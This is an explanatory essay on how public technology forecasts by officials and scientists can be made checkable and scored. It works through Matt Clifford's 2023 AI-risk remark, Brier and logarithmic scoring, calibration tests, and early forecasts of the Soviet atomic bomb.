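# Accountability and calibration of public technology forecasts by government advisers, officials and scientists

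## What must a public forecast say before anyone can check it?

A technology forecast is a statement that a technical event will happen, or probably will, by a stated time. Advisers, officials and well-known scientists make these forecasts in public, and governments use them when they set budgets, write laws and prepare for enemies. In the 1940s American officials wanted to know when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. Today the questions are more often about what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do and how soon. Some predicted events have happened years early, and others have happened late or never. People who want to hold forecasters accountable have proposed that they state probabilities, decide in advance how to judge the outcome, and enter their forecasts in a public registry. Often, though, nobody can check the original statement, and then these measures achieve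 little.

Matt Clifford made such a statement on 5 June 2023, in an interview on the British channel TalkTV. Clifford, a British technology investor, was advising Prime Minister Rishi Sunak on a new government taskforce for AI models of the kind behind ChatGPT, and also chaired ARIA, a state agency that funds research. The closest thing to a transcript is a report by the news agency PA, which The Irish Times published as *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons*. Clifford said that people could use AI "today" to create recipes for bioweapons or to launch large cyber attacks. Asked for the percentage chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he answered, "I think it is not zero." He then said that weapons and cyber attacks could bring "really very dangerous threats to humans that could kill many humans", though not all of them, "simply from where we would expect models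 to be in two years' time". He put the prediction that computers would surpass human intelligence in two years at the "bullish end of the spectrum".

The Irish Times stayed fairly close to this with a headline about technology that "could help produce killer weapons", but others did not. The Independent's headline, *AI could ‘kill many humans’ within two years, warns Sunak adviser*, has no human attacker, so a hurried reader will take it as a statement about deaths. Global Player's podcast blurb, *The Prime Minister's adviser says AI could 'kill many humans'*, had AI overtaking human intelligence and killing many people "within just 2 years". The Christian charity CARE changed the verb to "will" in the headline of *AI will soon be powerful enough to "kill many humans", adviser warns* (2023), but used "might" in the first sentence underneath.

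The National's *AI systems could kill many humans in two years without regulation* (2023) adds a condition to Clifford's forecast of many deaths. In the words The National quotes, he attached that condition to a different claim, that if people don't start thinking now about regulation and safety, the result will be "systems that are very powerful indeed". His sentence about many deaths has no such condition. In the fuller text that The Irish Times ran, that sentence opens with "If we go back to things like the bio weapons", but this only returns to an earlier topic.

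Some outlets picked a different event altogether. Mugglehead's *AI may outsmart people within two years, predicts U.K. government advisor* turned the timescale that Clifford had called bullish into Clifford's own prediction, and RNA News' *AI could outwit humans in two years, says UK government adviser* did much the same. Verdict, a business technology site, reported that Clifford saw a "zero" chance of AI wiping out humanity. This is almost certainly a slip in which a "not" went missing. PA gives the answer as a whole sentence and Verdict quotes a single word of it, and zero would have been a strange answer from someone who had just been discussing existential risk. (The Independent has "not zero" too, as do McShane (2023), in *AI could become powerful enough to create weapons and ‘kill many humans’*, for the radio station LBC. But both ran PA's text, so the three reports amount to one witness.)

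The Times then ran the headline "Two years to save the world, says AI adviser". Clifford objected to it in a Twitter thread, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #15* (2023). He wrote, "The headline doesn't reflect my view," and repeated that no one knows when AI will be smarter than people. The engineers' institution IET reported the objection as if Clifford had aimed it at the "kill many humans" headlines, while Verdict wrote that he had reaffirmed the interview in the thread. In the quoted passage, Clifford neither defends nor withdraws the sentence about many deaths.

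### The five parts

Suppose somebody had wanted to mark that sentence right or wrong two years later. They would have needed five things from it.

1. An event, described so that a stranger could tell whether it had happened. Clifford named threats that "could kill many humans". How many is many? Does a threat count if nobody carries it out?
2. A deadline. This is the best part of the remark: two years from the broadcast is 5 June 2025. Even so, it became "soon" at CARE and "as little as two years" at LBC, which makes it the near end of a range with no far end.
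3. A probability. "Could" is compatible with 1% and with 90%. When the interviewer did ask for a number, about extinction, the reply excluded only one.
4. Any conditions. A conditional forecast applies only if some other thing happens or fails to happen; otherwise it lapses, neither right nor wrong.
5. A judge, together with the rule that the judge is to apply. Forecasters call such a rule the resolution criteria: it says, in writing and in advance, what will count as the event having happened and who decides. Clifford offered none, and nobody on live television would.

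If a forecaster says only that events "could" happen, without giving probabilities, nobody can measure the forecaster's calibration. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, across the forecaster's whole record. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance will occur.

Conditions are easy to overlook, but an unclear condition alone could have made the forecast impossible to check. Suppose Clifford did mean the warning about deaths to hold only if the world failed to regulate. In November 2023 Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, with Clifford as one of the prime minister's two representatives. The following week Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that nine AI companies had agreed to let governments test their next models for extreme risks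 before release, but that the agreement was not binding and the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow" (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). The quotations don't show what Clifford would have counted as regulating. If it was enough for people to start thinking about safety, they plainly had, and the forecast lapsed within five months. If it required binding global rules, as PA's paraphrase suggests, the forecast still applied.

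Here is the remark with all five parts filled in, using invented numbers. There is a 2% chance that, by 5 June 2025, a biological or cyber attack will kill at least 1,000 people and a public inquiry will find that the attackers depended on an AI model. This estimate holds whatever governments do about regulation. Three named people will read the inquiry's report and decide whether the forecast came true. This version can turn out wrong, but it leaves out things that Clifford may have cared about, such as an attack that killed 900 people or a plot that the police broke up.

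### Two claims, two verdicts

Much of the trouble comes from "could", which has two meanings. "This car could do 150 miles an hour" describes what the car is capable of, which can be tested on a track. "It could rain" means the speaker can't rule out rain, so a dry day doesn't refute it. Clifford's sentence can be read as claiming that by June 2025 models would be capable enough to help someone kill many people. Several of the headlines read more like predictions that AI would have killed many people by then.

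The casualty claim was false. By June 2025, no known biological or cyber attack that depended on AI had killed large numbers of people. A reader can check this with little more than newspaper reports.

The capability claim takes more work to check, because somebody has to test the models. In June 2023 Clifford said people could use AI "today" for new bioweapon recipes and large cyber attacks. In November Clifford told the committee that the risk from current models was "relatively low", and that whether they could carry out a large cyber attack, or help plan a biological one from end to end, were "open questions". The two statements don't flatly contradict each other, because having a recipe is far from having a weapon, but a viewer in June would hardly have expected the November assessment.

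By the deadline, the developers had become less sure that their models could not give serious help towards a biological or similar weapon. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than its earlier models. It had not established that the model could give such help to people with basic technical training, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. Later government tests, however, found limits in what models could do. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* reported in October 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute, a state testing body, had seen models improve on biology questions but still struggle to design a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that biologists use to carry genes) from start to finish. Designing a plasmid is only a rough stand-in for the dangerous work, but if models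 tested in 2026 had trouble with it, those of June 2025 presumably did too.

Whether the forecast about capability was right depends on how much help AI had to give, which Clifford never specified. In June 2025, a leading developer could not rule out that AI gave novices some real advantage, but it very probably could not carry a complete biological project through. Anyone who now cites Clifford as the adviser who wrongly predicted mass death is judging a headline rather than the remark, and anyone who calls the remark vindicated has chosen a threshold after seeing the results.

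### Statements that resemble forecasts

Many of officials' statements about the future aren't meant as forecasts, and it's unfair to grade them as if they were. Examples of most types of these statements appeared in the week of the Clifford interview.

The technology minister, Paul Scully, told a conference that AI might lead to a dystopia or a utopia, and The Independent quotes him as saying, "Both can be possible." This is a scenario, which describes a future without saying how likely it is, to help people prepare.

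Sunak wanted Britain to host an AI summit that autumn. This was a goal, something the speaker intends to bring about. The Bletchley summit met it, which is evidence that the government could organise a summit but little evidence of its foresight.

A warning describes a harm in order to get someone to prevent it. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published one signed by many leading researchers and executives: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It gives no date or probability, and the signatories want the harm not to happen, so such warnings are hard to judge afterwards. A shared text can also go further than a signatory would alone. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2023), who signed the statement, concluded in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements".

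A sales claim is harder to spot, because it may be worded exactly like a forecast and differ only in what the speaker stands to gain. Highfield, in *How Britain can harness the AI revolution*, notes that the shortest estimates for human-level AI come "unsurprisingly from the bosses of AI companies". Having something to gain doesn't by itself make a claim wrong or uncheckable. Jack Clark of Anthropic, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), expected AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners "in late 2026, or early 2027". His claim has an event and a deadline, and it would have been a decent forecast if he had added a probability and said who would judge it.

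Clifford did make a proper forecast in November 2023, telling the committee that in 2024 companies would release models that "we expect" to have had 10 to 100 times the investment of GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT. The forecast has an event, a deadline and a numerical range. But Clifford took its baseline, GPT-4's cost of about $60 million, from rumour, so anyone checking the forecast would first have had to find out what the companies really spent.

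Officials and public figures still mix the types. In October 2026, Bill Gates warned that criminals with advanced AI could cause major cyber disruption within a year, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill Gates Warns Really 'Bad People' Will Exploit AI* (2026). His statement has almost the same form as Clifford's, a deadline joined to a "could", and will be just as hard to score in October 2027. Ken McCallum, head of the British security service MI5, separated present from future more carefully in a speech that month. Digital Journal's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) reported McCallum's claim that AI is "already supercharging" the contest between cyber attackers and defenders, which people can dispute now because it is about the present. On biological weapons, McCallum said only that AI "could" change the stakes. The warning of "potentially catastrophic risks" in SecurityWeek's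 *British Spy Chief Warns of AI’s ‘Catastrophic Risks’ and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (2026) is only a warning, so it would be a mistake to score it.

### What accountability can mean

People who say forecasters should be accountable may be asking for any of four things, and Clifford's case shows how much these differ.

The mildest form of accountability is explaining, which means giving reasons in public to someone entitled to ask. A forecaster can do this well and still be wrong. Parliament is good at getting officials to explain. At the November hearing Emran Mian, a senior official, assured the committee that the data protection regulator needed no new powers to deal with AI. The chair, Greg Clark, kept asking to see the assessment behind that view until Mian agreed to share it. It is harder to get an explanation of an adviser's forecast, because it isn't obvious whether the forecast is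 the adviser's own or the government's. When reporters asked Sunak's spokesman about Clifford's TalkTV remark, he said the government was "not complacent" about AI's risks, and neither adopted nor rejected Clifford's two-year forecast.

Scoring forecasters is stricter. It means comparing the probabilities they stated in many forecasts with what happened, and publishing the result. Nobody could have scored Clifford this way, because he gave no probabilities.

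Correcting means saying openly that an earlier statement was mistaken, or that one's view has changed. Clifford promptly corrected a newspaper. But the message itself changed between June and November, from what AI could do "today" to "relatively low" risk, and Clifford's answer to the committee did not mention the earlier version.

The last meaning is losing influence, when people stop asking or stop listening. Clifford continued to receive government roles after the interview. He represented the prime minister at the Bletchley summit, and in January 2025 the next prime minister, Keir Starmer, from the rival party, appointed him as adviser on AI opportunities. The two years ended on 5 June 2025. Eighteen days later, TechMarketView's *AI adviser Matt Clifford steps down from government role* (2025) reported that he would leave at the end of July. The reason given was to spend more time with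 his family, which was unrelated to the TalkTV interview.

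## How is a forecaster's record scored, and what does one miss show?

Suppose an adviser, unlike Clifford, puts a probability on each of ten forecasts that a judge can settle. The adviser says 90% every time, and six of the ten events happen. Six is clearly too few for that much confidence. It takes a scoring rule to measure how poor the record is and to tell whether a more cautious colleague did any better.

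The usual one comes from the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a way to grade rain forecasts that wouldn't tempt forecasters to say anything but what they thought. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A perfect record scores 0, and someone who was always certain and always wrong scores 1. (Brier added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so the original scale runs to 2.)

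The adviser who always said 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for each of the six events that happened and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 for each of the four that didn't. These add up to 3.30, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.33. A colleague who said 60% each time gets 0.16 six times and 0.36 four times, for a score of 0.24. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would score 0.25 whatever happened, which is better than the confident adviser's 0.33.

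### Why honesty pays

Suppose an adviser privately gives an event a 70% chance. If the adviser says 70% in public, the penalty will be 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, for an expected penalty of 0.21. Saying 90% raises the expected penalty to 0.25, and saying 100% raises it to 0.30. In general, someone who believes q and says p expects a penalty of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The speaker can't change q(1 − q), so the expected penalty is lowest when p equals q.

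Some scoring rules don't reward forecasters for stating their true beliefs. If the score is the plain gap between probability and outcome, without squaring, an adviser who thinks an event is 70% likely expects to lose 0.42 by saying so and only 0.30 by claiming certainty. Counting how often forecasters were on the right side of 50% gives 51% and 99% the same credit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) criticises several studies of AI forecasters for reporting that count. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters expect their best score by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if no other answer does as well. The Brier score is strictly proper. Brier remarked that a forecaster "is fooling nobody but himself" if he puts down only zeros and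 ones without the skill to justify them.

The other common proper rule is the logarithmic score, which Gneiting traces to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. On the ten forecasts above, the adviser who said 90% scores 0.98, the colleague who said 60% scores 0.67, and the person who always says 50% scores 0.69, so the order is the same as before. The two rules diverge when a near-certain forecast misses. A missed 90% forecast scores 0.81 under the Brier rule and 2.30 under the logarithmic rule. A missed 99% forecast scores 0.98 and 4.61, and a missed 100% forecast scores 1 and infinity. If an official once calls something impossible and is wrong, no number of later forecasts can make their average logarithmic penalty finite. That seems too harsh for a misstatement on television,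 but perhaps about right for advice on whether a reactor can melt down.

### What the 0.33 is made of

The adviser's score of 0.33 has two parts. The events the adviser put at 90% happened 60% of the time, and squaring that gap of 0.3 gives a calibration error of 0.09. The remaining 0.24 is 0.6 × 0.4, the uncertainty left for anyone who gives all ten events the same probability. The colleague who said 60% had no calibration error and so scored 0.24.

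Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, split any record's score the same way. They group the forecasts by stated probability. The calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the frequency with which its events happened, and the rest of the score is the average variance of the outcomes inside the groups. A forecaster can reduce that variance only by telling events apart. Suppose a third adviser gives 80% to five of the ten events, four of which happen, and 40% to the other five, two of which happen. This adviser is perfectly calibrated, like the colleague who said 60%, but scores 0.20, which is 0.04 lower than the colleague's score. The difference is due to discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

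A forecaster is worth consulting if they can tell likelier events from less likely ones (discrimination), and a check on calibration alone can penalise this ability. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave with 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred is elected, but the forecast doesn't distinguish between the cardinals. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners and 0.5% to each of the others, and one of the five wins. The events given 10% happened 20% of the time and those given 0.5% never happened, so the informed forecaster is the worse calibrated. The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly ranks the informed forecaster first, with about 0.0085 against 0.0099.

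### One miss

A calibrated adviser's 90% forecasts are wrong one time in ten, so a single miss can't prove that an adviser is poorly calibrated. It is still evidence, and its weight depends on how often the forecasts would be wrong if the adviser were not calibrated.

In a hypothetical group of 100 advisers, 80 are calibrated and 20 are so overconfident that the events they put at 90% happen only half the time. If each adviser makes one 90% forecast, on average eight of the calibrated advisers and ten of the overconfident ones will miss. Someone who was 80% sure that an adviser was calibrated should therefore be only 8/18 sure, or about 44%, after seeing one 90% forecast fail.

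If all 100 advisers instead say 55%, and the bad ones are much worse, so that events they put at 55% happen only a tenth of the time, then 36 calibrated advisers and 18 bad ones will miss. Trust that an adviser who missed is calibrated falls only to 36/54, or about 67%, because even calibrated advisers who say 55% should be wrong nearly half the time. If the events the bad advisers put at 55% happened half the time, trust would hardly move (78%).

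It can be fair to suspect that someone's 90% means 50%. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts and found that when forecasters gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained half the time. Political and economic experts have done worse. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, quoted in Foster and Vohra's *Calibration* (2011), found that between 1985 and 2005 optimists gave a 65% chance to rosy scenarios that happened about 15% of the time, while pessimists gave a 70% chance to bleak ones that happened about 12% of the time. Still, the suspicion needs some basis. If the worst anyone suspects is that the adviser's 90% means 80%, the missed 90% forecast lowers trust to 67%, rather than to the 44% that follows from suspecting it means 50%.

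After the fall to 44%, three successful 90% forecasts would raise trust to 82%, slightly above where it began. A second miss would instead lower it to 14%.

Hillary Clinton's defeat in the 2016 American presidential election caught out several forecasters at once. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) lists the chances of winning that four of them gave her on the morning of the vote. The last column below assumes 80% initial trust in each forecaster and that, if that trust is misplaced, events given such a probability happen half the time.

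| Forecaster | Chance of a Clinton win | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty | Trust left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 72% | 0.52 | 1.27 | 69% |
| The New York Times | 91% | 0.83 | 2.41 | 42% |
| The Huffington Post | 98% | 0.96 | 3.91 | 14% |
| Princeton Election Consortium | 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 | 7% |

All four had "got it wrong", but they don't deserve equal criticism. Their misses also aren't independent pieces of evidence against forecasting from polls. Sam Wang, co-founder of the Princeton group, blamed unusually large errors in the state polls, and the others used state polls too.

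### What an average can hide

Few public figures leave a record of even ten forecasts with probabilities, and ten is a small sample. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives a bound on how much luck can affect a comparison between two forecasters. If their forecasts typically differ by δ on N questions, luck can give the difference between their average Brier scores a standard deviation of up to δ/√N. For forecasts that typically differ by 0.1 over 100 questions, that is at most 0.01, so the scores need to differ by more than 0.02, or two standard deviations, before luck becomes a poor explanation.

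The two advisers who said 90% and 60% differ by 0.3 on ten questions, which puts the threshold at 0.19. Their scores are only 0.09 apart. If every one of the ten events really had a 75% chance, both advisers were 15 points out and neither was better, and yet six or fewer events would happen about 22% of the time. The record does count against the confident adviser's calibration, because someone whose 90% forecasts were sound would see six or fewer successes in ten only about 1.3% of the time. It just doesn't establish that the colleague is any better. (Both figures assume that the events are independent.)

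Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how long a forecaster would need to build a convincing record. A forecaster who picks the right winner 75% of the time needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone tossing a coin. If the true chance is always 89%, a forecaster who says 89% needs 2,588 years to reliably outscore one who says 85%. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that elections are independent and that the forecaster's skill never changes.

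Counting each state's result separately adds less to an election forecaster's record than one might expect, because an error that affects one state usually affects its neighbours. Grimmer and colleagues give the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy, over N states and T elections, as σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T, where σ² is the variance of a single result and ρ is the correlation between states. Adding states shrinks the first term but not the second. With a correlation of 0.2, fifty states in one election give less information than five independent results. An adviser who makes ten forecasts about what AI will do by 2030 has the same problem, because most of them will depend on how fast the whole field moves.

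Linked outcomes also weaken the incentive to forecast honestly. A proper scoring rule makes honesty best for someone who wants a good score on average, but someone who wants to come first may do better by gambling. Paleka and colleagues imagine a hidden coin that decides whether a long series of later tosses will favour heads or tails by two to one. Forecasters must commit before any toss. The honest forecast is 50% for each toss, but it will almost certainly score worse than that of either someone who assumes heads is favoured or someone who assumes tails is. They quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted structuring the answers "to maximize my probability of winning". Similarly, the technology adviser with the best score after a surprising decade may just have bet everything on the surprise.

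Brier scores also depend on the difficulty of the questions. Someone who correctly gives 5% to each of a long list of unlikely events can expect a score of 0.0475 without any skill at telling them apart, while a highly skilled forecaster of close elections may still score 0.20. In a small comparison of seven AI models, *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores to the question and 0.5% to the model that answered. Seven models are too few to estimate the smaller figure precisely, but the gap between the two is very large.

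Even when all forecasters answer the same mix of questions, the toss-ups affect their average scores most. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 toss-ups and 50 events that each have a 5% chance. A forecaster who knows exactly which rare events will happen, but has no skill on the toss-ups, scores about 0.125. Another forecaster, who has no insight into the rare events but cuts the penalty on the toss-ups from 0.25 to 0.15, scores about 0.10 and looks better, since lower scores are better. A government that worries mostly about rare disasters would want the opposite ranking.

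*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the difficulty of getting better information about a question from the difficulty of judging well with the same information. An official with secret briefings might outscore an outside scientist through access alone. The official would still be worth listening to, but the higher score wouldn't be evidence of better judgement.

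Finally, judges sometimes rule wrongly on whether a forecast came true. Paleka and colleagues mention repeated wrong or disputed rulings at Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on events, and an error rate of 1–5% when an AI search tool settled the questions in some of their earlier work. If judges get 5% of outcomes backwards, a calibrated adviser's 90% forecasts will seem to fail 14% of the time, so the missed forecast that lowered trust to 44% should lower it only to about 53%. Under the logarithmic score, such errors even penalise honesty, since one wrong ruling against a 99.9% forecast can outweigh the rest of the record. In a simple model by Paleka and colleagues, in which true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a forecaster facing a 5% error rate does best to keep every forecast between about 9% and 91%.

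### Passing the test without knowing anything

Another weakness of calibration is that a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the subject. Foster and Vohra (1998) showed this in *Asymptotic Calibration* by treating forecasting as a game in which a forecaster states the chance of rain each day and an opponent picks the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the opponent can make the forecasts badly calibrated by keeping the day dry whenever the rule gives 50% or more and making it rain otherwise. But if the forecaster chooses at random between several numbers, the opponent can't know in advance which one the forecaster will state. Foster and Vohra proved that a method of this kind can, in the long run, bring the stated probabilities as close as one likes to the observed frequencies, whatever the weather does.

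Their 2011 review contains a short proof for forecasts restricted to round steps, such as 0%, 10% and 20%. If the opponent had to reveal a plan first, even a partly random one, the forecaster could work out each day's chance of rain, round it to the nearest step, and be calibrated to within the rounding. The minimax theorem, a standard result in game theory, then guarantees that some random strategy does as well without the forecaster seeing the plan. The review also describes a broader result by the economist Alvaro Sandroni. If a test of a single forecaster ends after a finite number of forecasts, and someone who knew the true probabilities would very likely pass it, then an ignorant forecaster can very likely pass it too.

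Government advisers are unlikely to be using this method, because it needs a long run of forecasts, with each outcome known before the next forecast is due. Someone forecasting technologies ten years ahead has neither. There are much easier ways to look calibrated. Foster and Hart point out that if it rains every other day, someone who says 50% every day is as well calibrated as someone who gets every day exactly right. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that even a truthful forecaster will sometimes fail a calibration test if its margin of error is small enough. For example, ten sound and independent 90% forecasts produce exactly nine successes only 39% of the time.

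An ignorant forecaster can match the frequency of rain in the long run but will do worse than a rival who knows which days will be wet. Comparing forecasters with each other can therefore show which one is informed. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative testing of experts*, proved that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test of their track records can identify which one, to any desired precision, within a fixed finite time. If neither knows them, the test will tend to pick the luckier one.

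Comparing forecasters also accounts for unequal difficulty, provided that they answer the same questions. Gneiting and Raftery regard scores as directly comparable only when they refer to the same set of situations. Forecasting tournaments are designed to meet this condition, but advisers and scientists who speak in public choose their own subjects. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes two scores that adjust for difficulty. An adjusted Brier score subtracts the penalty that a betting market's price would have earned on the same question. The "peer score" used by the forecasting site Metaculus compares a forecaster's logarithmic score with those of everyone else who answered. Both scores work only if other people have also put numbers on the question.

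If nobody else has forecast the same events, a forecaster can be compared with a crude rule. Weather forecasters use the long-run average for the place and season, and report the result as a skill score. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the crude rule, and a negative score is worse. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper, meaning that forecasters can gain by stating a probability other than the one they believe, although with the Brier version this gain becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. If the crude rule is to say 50% every time, the colleague who said 60% has a skill score of 0.04, and the adviser who said 90% has one of −0.32.

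## What did advisers and scientists predict about earlier technologies, and what happened?

Almost everyone who forecast when the Soviet Union would get an atomic bomb put the date too late. The first Soviet test was on 29 August 1949, four years after American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The question was unusually easy. As the historian Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the forecasters had one country to watch and a technology whose details Americans already knew. They gave no probabilities, so we can't calculate their Brier scores, but we can check their dates against an unusually clear outcome.

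General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American atomic bomb. In late 1945 he gave three different estimates of how long another country would need to build one. At the War Department on 28 September, he estimated three years for the science and five years "by major effort" for the industrial problems, or seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. On 9 October he told a House committee that another great power would need 5 to 20 years, depending on how hard it tried and how far it "threw security to the winds". On 29 November he told a Senate committee that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years, "more likely the latter", if they worked in complete secrecy.

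These forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because they assume different conditions. The first is also ambiguous. If its three years of science and five of industry overlap, Groves was saying that a hurried Soviet effort could produce a bomb by September 1950, only a year later than it actually did. If they don't overlap, the date is 1953. But a senator who heard only the November testimony would have had 1965 in mind.

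| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Perhaps six years | 2 years too late |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | Perhaps two years | 20 months too early |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | Five years | About 2 years too late |
| CIA's estimates office | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | 4 months to 4 years too late |
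| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | At least four years | At least 2 years 8 months too late |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | January 1951 | 16 months too late |
| CIA | July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953 | Nearly 4 years too late |

Compton, who had directed the laboratory that built the first reactor, added that he wouldn't be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, wrote in April 1948 that they would not have one "for a long time to come", and in 1954 called this "a bad guess". Vandenberg did better on his second attempt, writing in April 1946 that the secret would probably last no more than five years. This was correct, though an outer limit is easier to get right than a specific date.

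### More precise, less accurate

The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates was responsible for the American government's best estimate of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the office's forecasts. In October 1946 the analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953, but warned that any such estimate was "at best educated guesswork". In December 1947 they doubted that the Soviets could build one before 1953 and were almost certain they couldn't before 1951. By July 1948, President Truman could read in the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) that mid-1950 was the earliest date "remotely possible" and mid-1953 the most probable. The intelligence branches of the State Department, Army and Air Force agreed, as did the Atomic Energy Commission.

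The CIA repeated this forecast of mid-1953 on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. According to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of the declassified documents, CIA analysts gave the same date again on 20 September, after an American aircraft had picked up radioactive dust from the explosion.

Steury writes that the forecasts became "more precise but less accurate". The earliest date in the first forecast was four months too late. Over three years of analysis, the CIA narrowed that range to a single most probable date, at the later end. If mid-1950 was the first date even remotely possible, the chance of a test in August 1949 must have been close to zero, so a logarithmic score would have penalized the CIA severely. Giving two dates left some room for argument afterwards. The agency's director told Congress that the error was a few months, which is true only of the earlier date.

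### Ore, calcium and a late clock

The analysts had hoped to follow Soviet physics through published papers, but Soviet security soon made that impossible, so they turned to things they could count, above all uranium. An Anglo-American trust had bought up nearly all the world's known supply, and prewar geological surveys showed little high-grade ore in the Soviet Union. But the surveys were out of date. By 1946 the Soviets were mining poor but usable deposits in the Urals, and Western analysts had no direct evidence that these deposits existed.

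They did have indirect evidence. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant had begun making metallic calcium for the Soviets. Very pure calcium can be used to turn uranium compounds into the metal that reactors need. The Soviets wanted 30 tons of calcium a month, enough to make perhaps 60 tons of uranium metal. American firms made three to five tons a year for non-atomic uses. Lowenhaupt, who tracked the shipments with other intelligence analysts, describes the work in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*. Shipping papers showed that three rail cars of calcium left in July 1947 for Elektrostal, a town near Moscow where captured and recruited German specialists were making uranium metal.

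In June 1947 the analysts wrote that this much calcium pointed to two large reactors for making plutonium, the explosive in one type of bomb. But they believed the Soviets didn't have enough ore for such a project. They trusted the ore estimate and concluded that the programme was going badly. Lowenhaupt later called this "hubris" because nobody had considered that the ore estimate might be too low. In mid-1949 the figures still didn't match. The stock of distilled calcium could have produced 1,500 tons of uranium metal, while the ore estimate implied a probable 850 tons.

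According to the July 1948 memorandum to Truman, earlier estimates of Soviet uranium reserves had been too low. The CIA so raised its estimate of how many bombs the Soviets could make by 1955, to at most 20 if they built the first in 1953. It did not change its dates for the first bomb, mid-1950 and mid-1953.

Still, calcium is better evidence of how large a programme is than of when it will finish. The analysts calculated the date differently. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans had started in December 1942, and that in the worst case they would continue at the American pace. The Americans had taken a little over 31 months from starting that reactor to their first test. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit". But the first Soviet reactor had started up on Christmas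 Day 1946. Adding the same interval to that date gives early August 1949, three weeks before the actual test.

For this stretch, the American timeline was a nearly perfect guide to the Soviet programme, perhaps by luck, although Steury argues that American experience "did not offer a valid timeline". The analysts dated the start about six months too late. They also treated the American pace as the fastest possible and thought the Soviets would probably be much slower. According to Lowenhaupt, the engineers in charge were used to working out the minimum time for a job and then judging the likely slippage. Here they allowed three years for slippage. That wasn't absurd, since Gordin notes that no country has ever built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did. But the Soviets knew from the start that a bomb would work, and they had spies inside the American project, who by Burr's account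 saved them a year or two. Until at least 1950, the CIA's analysts did not believe that the spying had helped.

### Secrecy and the meaning of "five years"

Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to predict later dates for a Soviet bomb, and did worse. Groves knew that the Americans had cornered the known uranium, while most other forecasters did not. He was also an engineer who thought the hard part was the industry, whereas the physicists thought it was the physics. The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on about a dozen people, and some of those who gave early dates were hardly outsiders. Bethe, for example, had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Institutional interests may also explain some of the differences. The Air Force, which would deliver American bombs, favoured an early date, while the Navy, which had reason to fear becoming obsolete, favoured a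 late one.

Secrecy also kept people from checking each other's reasoning. Many of them said "five years", and their agreement was reassuring, but they meant different things by having the bomb. It could mean knowing how to make one, running a reactor, testing a device, building up a stockpile, or being able to hit Chicago, and these events could be years apart. People who said five years in 1945 said it again in 1947 and 1949, so the predicted date kept getting later.

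Some of the information the forecasters needed was in the Library of Congress. TIME's *Russian Manhattan Project* describes a later study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the Air Force. The study's two researchers found that Soviet atomic work had begun at about the same time as American work, and they got most of their information from Soviet scientific journals in the library.

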